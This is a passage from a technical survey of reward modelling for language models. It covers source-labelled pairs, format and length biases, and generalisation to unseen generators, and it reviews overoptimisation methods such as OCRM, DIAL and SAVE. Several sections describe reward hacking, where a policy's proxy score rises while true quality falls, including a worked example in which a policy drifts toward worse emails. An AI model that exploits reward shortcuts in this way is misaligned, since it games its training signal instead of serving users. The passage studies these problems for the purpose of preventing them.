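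Rewriting an answer gives closer control. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) makes three rewrites of the preferred answer in each of 300 pairs. Two of the rewrites have the same content but different lengths, so a reward model that consistently scores the longer one higher has a length bias.

### Why a common ancestor helps

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) studied which source-labelled pairs make the best reward model when a developer has demonstrations but no human preferences. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for prompts from two parts of Anthropic's preference data. For the Harmless part, the policy was GPT-2, and 25,600 demonstrations remained after GPT-4's content filter blocked many of the requests. For the Helpful part, the policy was Gemma 2B, with 42,700 demonstrations.

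Sun and van der Schaar warn against pairing GPT-4's demonstrations with the initial policy's answers, because the two models differ in many small ways, such as their choice of verbs, and these differences can dominate the reward. They instead fine-tuned the policy on the demonstrations, then used the fine-tuned policy's answers as winners and the initial policy's answers as losers.

The professor's email shows why this can help. Suppose fine-tuning on the writers' emails raises the small model's politeness from 30% to 85% but doesn't change its vocabulary. The table shows how much each trait adds to the ideal reward.

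| Winners | Losers | Politeness | Uncommon word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers | Initial model | 3.04 | 9.19 |
| Writers | Fine-tuned model | 0.46 | 9.19 |
| Fine-tuned model | Initial model | 2.58 | 0 |

The last two rows add up to the first. If f is the fine-tuned model's probability for an email, then

log(p/q) = log(p/f) + log(f/q)

The term log(f/q) contains only what fine-tuning changed. Habits of the initial model that remained after fine-tuning appear in both f and q, so they cancel. The term log(p/f) contains what the model did not learn from fine-tuning, which in this example is mostly vocabulary. Sun and van der Schaar make the same point about pairing demonstrations with the fine-tuned policy's answers. These answers are closer to the demonstrations in quality, so an even larger part of the remaining difference is irrelevant.

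This benefit depends on imperfect fine-tuning. If the small model had also learned the writers' vocabulary, the last row would also show 9.19 for an uncommon word. A model that imitated the writers perfectly would produce the same pairs as the writers. Common descent therefore offers little protection against habits that are easy to copy, such as bold headings.

Sun and van der Schaar had the fine-tuned policy write several answers to each prompt, then used each reward model to pick one. This is a good test because all the answers come from one source. Public reward models scored the chosen answers. By those scores, the reward model trained to prefer the fine-tuned policy's answers over the initial model's did best of the three trained on source-labelled pairs, and it matched or beat one trained on preference pairs.

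GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with each other and with the fine-tuned policy's ordinary answers. In the table, "source-labelled" means fine-tuned versus initial, and results are percentages.

| Task | Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | Source-labelled vs no selection | 67.7 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Harmless | Preference-trained vs no selection | 48.6 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
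| Harmless | Source-labelled vs preference-trained | 42.2 | 35.1 | 22.7 |
| Helpful | Source-labelled vs no selection | 93.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Helpful | Preference-trained vs no selection | 94.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Helpful | Source-labelled vs preference-trained | 31.8 | 29.8 | 38.3 |

The source-labelled reward model was clearly better than the other on Harmless and somewhat worse on Helpful, though Sun and van der Schaar say the two perform equally well. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and also judged the answers, so in both cases a reward model that had learned GPT-4's style might have won comparisons without choosing better content.

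They also compared their method with SPIN, which in its first round pairs demonstrations against the fine-tuned policy's answers. On Harmless, the fine-tuned policy averaged 1.785 under a public reward model. SPIN scored 1.769 after three rounds, while picking the best of 50 answers with the source-labelled reward model scored 2.333. This fits their argument, but choosing from 50 answers is a large advantage in itself.

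### An early test on unfamiliar generators

If a classifier has learned what good text is like, it should still work when the bad text comes from a model that wasn't used in its training. Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Real or Fake?* with classifiers that distinguish human from machine text. Their generators are now old, so the accuracies are of historical interest, but few later experiments vary the source of the machine text so systematically.

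Each example was 160 tokens long. In the machine-written examples, a generator wrote only 20 or 40 of the tokens, and the rest was real text. The table shows the accuracy of the same type of transformer classifier in several pairings. Guessing would give 50%.

| Negatives in training | Negatives in testing | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network, Wikipedia | Convolutional network, Wikipedia | 92.9 |
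| Convolutional network, Wikipedia | Small transformer, Wikipedia | 81.2 |
| Small transformer, Wikipedia | Small transformer, Wikipedia | 87.9 |
| Small transformer, Wikipedia | Convolutional network, Wikipedia | 86.5 |
| Larger transformer, books | Larger transformer, books | 91.7 |
| Larger transformer, books | Larger transformer, news | 63.5 |
| Larger transformer, books | Larger transformer, Wikipedia | 59.1 |
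| Larger transformers, all three | Larger transformer, news | 88.5 |
| Larger transformers, all three | Transformer seven times as large, news | 65.4 |
| Larger transformers, all three | GPT-2 small, web pages | 82.2 |
| Larger transformers, all three | GPT-2 medium, web pages | 73.8 |

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the classifiers generalised well to new architectures and less well to new training data. For weak negatives, though, it matters which generator the classifier is trained on. The convolutional network was a slightly weaker generator than the small transformer, with a perplexity of 35.4 compared with 33.5. A classifier trained on the convolutional network's text lost 11.7 points when tested on the transformer's text. A classifier trained on the transformer's text lost only 1.4 points when tested on the convolutional network's text.

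Generator size mattered even more. On news, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 65.4% when the test generator was seven times as large as the training generator. A bigger, bidirectional classifier scored 94.1% on the training generator but only 64.7% on the larger one, so its improvement did not transfer.

The training negatives came from top-k sampling, which could itself be a clue to their source. In a test on whole texts from the smallest GPT-2, a classifier that had never seen GPT-2's output was 93.3% accurate on top-k samples and 66.0% accurate on samples drawn without the top-k limit.

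Bakhtin and colleagues also damaged real Wikipedia text by replacing words or swapping neighbouring ones. On average, every kind of damage made the classifier rate the text as more human, while the language model correctly gave it a lower probability. They infer that the classifiers had learned the regularities of generated text rather than those of real text. This can happen with a density ratio, which rises whenever damage lowers a text's probability under the generator by a larger factor than its probability under human writers. Using such a classifier as a reward model would reward some kinds of error.

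### Newer reward models and unseen sources

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable test on reward models built from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The training answers came from 17 language models, and the test answers came either from the same 17 or from four others. Another reward model, ArmoRM, judged which answer in each pair was better.

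The researchers measured agreement with ArmoRM by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. For one ordinary reward model, τ on new prompts was 0.705 when the answers came from familiar models and 0.587 when they came from unfamiliar ones. Ignoring ties, agreement dropped from about 85% of pairs to 79%.

This drop is much smaller than the classifiers' drop on the larger generator, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the judged labels alone. Some of this drop may also be unrelated to style, because the four new models' answers could have been closer in quality and harder to rank. Hong and colleagues recommend collecting preference data from a variety of models. Their result shows that 17 models were not enough to remove the problem, but not how much worse it would have been with fewer.

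They also added a penalty that keeps the average score in each training batch near zero. On the RM-Bench benchmark, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs, which differ only subtly, from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy barely changed. One would expect this pattern if the reward model relied less on a cue that helps with easy pairs but misleads it on hard ones.

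### Shortcuts through format and length

ArmoRM, which that experiment used as its standard of quality, is noticeably biased by formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers with a particular format feature and made a second version of each with the feature removed. This gave them 200 pairs per feature that differed only in format. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half. A model with no preference would score 50.

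| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |

FsfairX is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several biases other than its preference for lists, which became stronger.

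Very little data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs without bold text or lists, and it preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0% of the time. They then added pairs whose only difference was that the winner had the feature and the loser didn't. When these pairs amounted to 0.7% of the original data, the preference rose to 88.0% for bold text and, in a separate run, to 77.5% for lists.

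Such contrasts can make up far more than 0.7% of source-labelled data, though they are usually mixed with differences in content. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, 43% of preferred answers and 17% of rejected ones contained bold text. Suppose a stronger and a weaker generator used bold text at those rates, independently of each other. Only the stronger generator's answer would have bold text in 36% of pairs, and only the weaker generator's in 10%. When just one answer had bold text, that answer would be labelled the winner 79% of the time, regardless of content.

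Length is also a strong clue. Preferred answers in the AlpacaEval data averaged 325 words and rejected ones 239. In human judgements from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the averages were 192 and 160. Some of the longer answers were surely better, so the correlation can't show how much of the preference is for length itself. The otherwise identical pairs are more informative for that reason.

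### Making the source less useful as a clue

A trainer can match the two answers in each pair on length and format, so that these features don't help to predict the winner. But strict matching discards a lot of data. In the example with uncommon words, only 2% of pairs have an uncommon word in both emails or in neither. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair that included bold text or a list, they lost 57% of their data. Average accuracy across the four categories of RewardBench fell from 84.5% to 78.4%, even though they had removed test pairs in which only one answer contained bold text or a list.

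Another weakness of matching is that the reward model can keep a preference for a trait from its earlier training. If no pair compares an email that has an uncommon word with one that doesn't, adding 10 to the score of every email with an uncommon word leaves the loss unchanged, so the data neither teach a preference for uncommon words nor remove an existing one. An existing preference may be why the reward model trained without any bold text still preferred it 57.5% of the time, although with 200 test pairs that figure could be partly chance. Balanced data avoid this problem because, when the trait appears in only one of the two answers and equally often in the winner and the loser, the loss pushes the score for the trait towards zero.

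Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping all the data and training two scores at once, one for quality and one for format, with the pairwise loss applied to their sum. An extra term penalises any correlation between the quality score and a count of the format feature, and encourages a correlation between the format score and that count. This lowered the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 85.7%, slightly higher than without the correction. But the method works only for traits that someone has identified and can count.

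Paraphrasing covers traits that nobody has listed. *reWordBench* (2025) describes training a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The model was also more robust to kinds of rewording not used in training, and using it for alignment led to better outputs.

Using several generators on each side makes any one generator's habits less informative. Suppose four strong sources supply the winners, and one of them favours uncommon words, at a rate of 99% compared with 1% for the others. The average rate among winners is then 25.5%. If the losers' rate is still 1%, an uncommon word adds 3.52 to the reward instead of 9.19. It adds nothing if one of four weak generators has the same habit. Habits that all the strong sources share, such as writing longer answers, remain just as informative.

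Having a judge label each pair is the most direct way to stop an answer's source from determining its label. Even when many models write the answers, each model can win some comparisons and lose others. However, the labels still reflect the judge's preferences. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.5% of the time, so a reward model trained on its judgements could learn to favour bold text even if every answer came from the same policy.

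## What happens when the policy outgrows the source of its negatives?

Developers often train a reward model on outputs from an early version of the policy. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards outputs with high scores, which look less and less like those in the reward model's training data. At some point the score keeps rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

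Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models to imitate it. Later researchers have adopted this setup because it lets them measure the "true" score throughout training without paying for human judgements.

### How the score and the quality come apart

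Suppose the quality of an email to the professor depends only on how many apologies it contains. One is best, and three are worse than none. The reward model can't represent this, because its score is θ times the number of apologies. A judge compares random pairs of the early policy's emails and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards.

| Apologies | True reward | Early policy | Policy after reinforcement learning |
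| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 3 | −1 | 1% | 81% |

With unlimited pairs, θ converges to about 1.18, because most pairs that differ in apologies compare an email with one apology to an email with none. The last column shows the best policy for that score when the early policy is the reference and β = 0.4. The average score rises from 0.6 to 3.2, but the average true reward falls from 0.95 to −0.52. If the judge compared pairs of emails from the new policy instead, θ would converge to about −1.46.

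*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this argument in general form. The reward model parameters that minimize expected loss on the early policy's pairs differ from those that minimize it on the current policy's pairs, so more data from the early policy brings the estimate closer to the wrong parameters. The policy's updates depend on these parameters, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data and reinforcement learning.

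As with other judged pairs, this bias disappears if the reward model can represent the true reward and the early policy covers every output. In the example, a separate score for each number of apologies would be enough. With source-labelled pairs, the score would still depend on the generator.

### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), keeps the early policy's pairs and their labels but multiplies each pair's loss by

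w = [ current(y⁺|x) · current(y⁻|x) ] / [ early(y⁺|x) · early(y⁻|x) ]

Each pair's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the early one. The probability of the prompt and the probability of the judge's choice appear in both, so they cancel. The expected weighted loss then equals the expected loss on new pairs compared by the same judge. In the example, pairs with two apologies in one email and three in the other make up one in 2,500 of the early pairs. Their weight of about 340 raises their share to 14%, and θ converges to −1.46 without any new labels.

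Correcting the shift requires dividing by the early policy's probabilities. Weighted Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, multiplies the loss by the current policy's probabilities without this division. Ackermann and colleagues show that this corrects the shift only if the early policy gave every output the same probability.

They also prove a bound on the remaining error, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows but is proportional to the largest possible weight. In the example, ten thousand pairs have an effective sample size of only about two. The problem again grows with reply length. If the current policy gives each token of two 100-token replies a probability 10% higher than the early policy did, the pair has a weight of about 190 million.

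To keep the variance down, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments, so a weight of 190 million becomes 1.02. They also limited the largest weights by mixing the two policies in the denominator.

In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every update to the policy, but the researchers retrained it after every 100,000 outputs. Each time, they also made the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, since the corrected reward model should be most accurate near that policy. Retraining after every 25,000 or 50,000 outputs worked less well. They suspected this was because each retraining also reset the network that predicts the policy's average reward, which then needs time to become accurate again.

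In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs in place of human judges. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which this model preferred the trained policy's output to the dataset's reference output. Standard training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the 6.9-billion-parameter policy, which used a related algorithm.

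| Task and policy | DPO | Standard training | OCRM, one retraining | OCRM, two retrainings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Short instructions, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
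| Short instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Only the first row averages several runs. OCRM beat standard training in every row, but it isn't clear how much the weights contributed. In a separate test on summaries with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two, so the new reference alone gave nearly nine tenths of the gain from one retraining and about two thirds of the gain from two. Just weakening the KL penalty helped less.

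Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no sign that stronger correction worked better. The ablation also lacks a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would show whether retraining helps by itself.

Better evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem where the researchers used the full weights. Each action is a point on a plane, and the reward model has only four hidden units. Standard training stalled, while three rounds with the corrected reward model produced a policy close to the best possible one.

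### What the weights can't repair

Reweighting works only on pairs that already exist. If the early policy never wrote an email with four apologies, reweighting can't show how a judge would rate one. The score of such an email depends entirely on how the reward model generalises. Wegmann's fixed lattices similarly left the scores of missing transcriptions unchecked.

The average weight can at least help detect poor coverage. It should be 1 under the early policy, but if 90% of the current policy's outputs come from a region that the early pairs don't cover, it will be about 0.01 in the data, because both outputs in a pair have to come from the remaining 10%.

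Another practical limit is that a developer needs the generator's probability for every output in the data. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover preference data from other, unknown policies.

When pairs are labelled by source, with the human response as the winner, the developer should reweight only the loser, by current(y⁻|x)/q(y⁻|x). The ideal score then becomes log(p/current policy), as it would with on-policy negatives, but the developer has to recalculate the weights as the policy changes.

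### Drawing negatives from the latest policy

New samples from the current policy avoid these extreme weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, use them to learn a reward from demonstrations alone. Their objective has two levels:

choose r to maximise the average of log π_r(y|x) over the demonstrations,

where π_r is the policy that maximises: average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

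The lower level finds the best policy for a given reward. The upper level adjusts the reward until that policy makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. Since π_r is proportional to reference · exp(r/β), the gradient for one prompt is

(1/β) · [ average of ∇r(x,y) over demonstrations − average of ∇r(x,ỹ) over outputs ỹ from π_r ]

This is the maximum likelihood gradient again, with samples from the policy supplying the average over all outputs. One round of the algorithm goes as follows:

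1. The current policy writes an answer to each of a set of prompts that have demonstrations.
2. For each prompt, training raises the demonstration's reward and lowers the reward of the policy's answer.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy with the new reward, keeping it close to the reference.
4. The updated policy writes the negatives for the next round.

If the reward could take any value, this would lead to the same policy as direct imitation. Li and colleagues argue that a bounded reward makes the result less extreme. Suppose the reference policy gives three replies equal probability, and the third is the only demonstration. Direct imitation moves all the probability to that reply. If rewards must lie between 0 and 3β, the best policy gives it 91% and each of the others about 4.5%.

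Their experiments with a separate reward model used only one round, so they didn't test whether new negatives help. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) develop the alternating version further and report that it beat both direct imitation and SPIN. They credit its separate reward model, which SPIN lacks.

Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the policy's own probabilities define the reward. SPIN is a special case in which the policy answers all the prompts before each round of training, but the general version can split the prompts into smaller groups and use a more recent policy to answer each group. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

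| Passes through the demonstrations | Times the policy wrote new negatives | Pythia 1.4B | Zephyr 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 (SPIN) | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| 4 | 2 (SPIN) | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| 4 | 10 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 38.02 | 60.25 |

Li and colleagues give the last Pythia average as 37.57, but the six scores they list average 38.02. Pythia started at 37.27 and Zephyr at 59.48. More frequent updates helped Pythia a little after four passes. For Zephyr, ten updates were no better than two, and sixteen were worse. The policy probably didn't change enough in four passes for slightly older negatives to matter much.

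### When the policy catches up with the demonstrations

The average push on an output's reward is (p − π)/β, where p is the output's probability under the writers and π is its probability under the policy. The push is zero when p = π. The next table uses the same three kinds of reply to the professor. The writers' shares are still 80%, 15% and 5%, and all the pairs are source-labelled.

| Policy's shares: good, subtly wrong, grossly wrong | Winner is better | Loser is better | Push on the good reply, times β |
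| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, 10%, 70% | 74.5% | 4.5% | +0.60 |
| 50%, 48%, 2% | 40.3% | 12.4% | +0.30 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 0 |
| 95%, 4%, 1% | 4.2% | 19.2% | −0.15 |

In the remaining pairs, both replies are of the same kind. When the policy matches the writers, the labels contain no information about quality, and individual pairs add only noise. Stopping there is reasonable if the aim is to imitate the writers.

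The last row shows a more worrying case, in which the policy has become better than its demonstrations. This can happen through other training, such as reinforcement learning with judged pairs. Most of the policy's good replies are then false negatives, and continued training on source labels lowers their score. The ideal rewards become −0.17 for the good reply, 1.32 for the subtly wrong one and 1.61 for the grossly wrong one, so the reward model ranks the three in reverse order of quality. At this point the developer needs either better demonstrations or a judge to compare the two replies in each pair.

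### Aligning new outputs with old pairs

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, by Wu and Choudhury (2025), describes a way to use the policy's new outputs without judging them. The method, DIAL, combines the old judged pairs with unlabelled new outputs. Its loss is

−log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) on the old pairs + λ · W(old outputs, new outputs)

W is the Wasserstein distance between the reward model's internal representations of the old and new outputs. It measures how far, on average, the representations of the old outputs would have to move for their distribution to match that of the new ones. A second small network, the critic, estimates this distance by giving the two groups average scores that are as different as possible, subject to a limit on how quickly its score can change as the representation changes. Training then adjusts the reward model's underlying language model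 to reduce that difference. This is meant to place good new outputs near good old ones, where the reward model's scores are already reliable.

Wu and Choudhury give the bound

error on new outputs ≤ error on old outputs + (K/2) · W

where K limits how quickly the reward can change as the output changes, and the error is the average probability that the model assigns to the wrong order. The bound takes for granted that true preferences carry over between similar outputs. In the example with apologies, the reward model could align "more apologies" in the old emails with "more apologies" in the new ones and carry over exactly the wrong rule. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the method can align the wrong features.

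One test of DIAL during reinforcement learning used questions that a model should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. After each of 20 rounds of PPO, a 2-billion-parameter policy wrote one answer to each of 227 prompts, and DIAL adapted the reward model to those answers. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out questions than with a fixed reward model, averaged over three runs. But the task has only two kinds of correct behaviour, so old and new answers are probably easier to align than old and new emails, which can go wrong in many ways.

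### Letting the reward model label new outputs

SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), goes further and updates the reward model with labels from its own scores. It gives the reward model a second output, V(x), which predicts the average reward of the current policy's answers to a prompt. The policy writes several answers to each prompt. Those that score at least V(x) become positives, and the rest become negatives. SAVE discards answers that score too close to V(x), but relaxes this filter as training continues. It also skips any prompt without at least one answer on each side of V(x).

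The loss for the negatives is

−log [ exp(V(x)) / ( exp(V(x)) + Σ exp(r(x,y)) ) ], summed over the negatives y

The denominator is a partition function with only a few terms, in which V(x) takes the place of the winner. If V(x) is 2 and the two negatives score 1.5 and 0, the loss pushes their scores by −0.35 and −0.08, so the negative closer to the average gets the larger push. A similar loss raises the positives' scores relative to V(x), though positives also compete with one another. Training then fits V(x) to the new average, and the updated reward model scores the same answers for the policy's next update.

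Labelling the policy's answers by the reward model's own scores adds no information about what people prefer. If the reward model wrongly gives an email with three apologies an above-average score, the email is labelled a positive. Wang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, updating the policy also leads it to answers on which the reward model has a higher loss. But that loss is calculated from the reward model's own labels, so the proof doesn't show that training corrects its mistakes.

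Even so, SAVE slightly improved a strong 3-billion-parameter reward model already trained on human-preference data. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six reward-model benchmarks, with two different policies supplying the new answers.

| Further training of the reward model | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Existing preference pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
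| New answers, highest score against lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| New answers, group's average score in place of V(x) | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

With the Qwen3 policy, SAVE had the best result on all six benchmarks. With the Qwen2.5 policy, accuracy on one of them fell from 68.4% to 67.5%. The best test of whether answers from a changing policy help is the comparison with a frozen policy, over which they added 0.3 and 0.8 points. About two thirds of the larger gain came from one benchmark, JudgeBench.

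Policies trained with the updated reward model also performed better. The Qwen3 policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the original reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and a win rate of 30.2% on Arena-Hard. A fresh policy trained with the updated reward model reached 54.2% and 33.9%. Language models judged these comparisons too, and Wang and colleagues say that human evaluations would be stronger evidence.

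Retraining the reward model on new outputs with unreliable labels can also be worse than not updating it. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method, Reward Learning on Policy, which retrains the reward model on new outputs with synthetic labels. The method did worse than standard training in three of four comparisons. On summaries with Pythia 1B, its average win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for standard training, and its results varied widely between runs.

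### Mixing old and new negatives

Negatives sampled from the current policy contain the mistakes it makes now. Reinforcement learning already produces these samples, but people may still have to judge them. A reward model trained only on new negatives may also get worse at detecting mistakes that the policy has stopped making, and the policy can return to those mistakes if their scores rise.

The density-ratio formula shows why mixing negatives from the old weak generator with negatives from the strong policy could help. With this mixture, the ideal reward is the log-ratio between the writers' probability and the mixture's probability.

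| Share of negatives from the weak generator | Good | Subtly wrong | Grossly wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.47 | −1.16 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.53 | −1.08 | −0.57 |
| 50% | 0.83 | −0.66 | −1.97 |
| 100% | 1.39 | 0.41 | −2.64 |

With only new negatives, the grossly wrong reply ranks first. Replacing a tenth of them with old negatives moves the grossly wrong reply below the good one and barely changes the gap between the good and subtly wrong replies. An even split puts all three in the correct order. These numbers are illustrative, since the best share of old negatives depends on how common each mistake is.

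There is little direct evidence on the right mixture. In the closest experiment, Wu and Choudhury transferred preferences about English legal advice to Korean. For a fixed amount of data, accuracy was highest with about 60% labelled English and 40% unlabelled Korean examples. The same split may not work for a reward model, because the experiment mixed languages rather than successive policies, and the Korean examples weren't negatives.

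The evidence on forgetting is also indirect. SAVE's updates used only new answers, yet accuracy on RewardBench rose from 93.0% to 93.6% and 93.9%. When the group's average score replaced V(x), accuracy fell to about 83%, so updates on new answers can make a reward model worse at comparisons it used to get right. The classifiers in Bakhtin et al. (2019) transferred well from a better generator to a slightly worse one, which suggests that new negatives can cover some older mistakes. But those two generators were much closer in quality than an early checkpoint and a policy after long reinforcement learning are likely to be.
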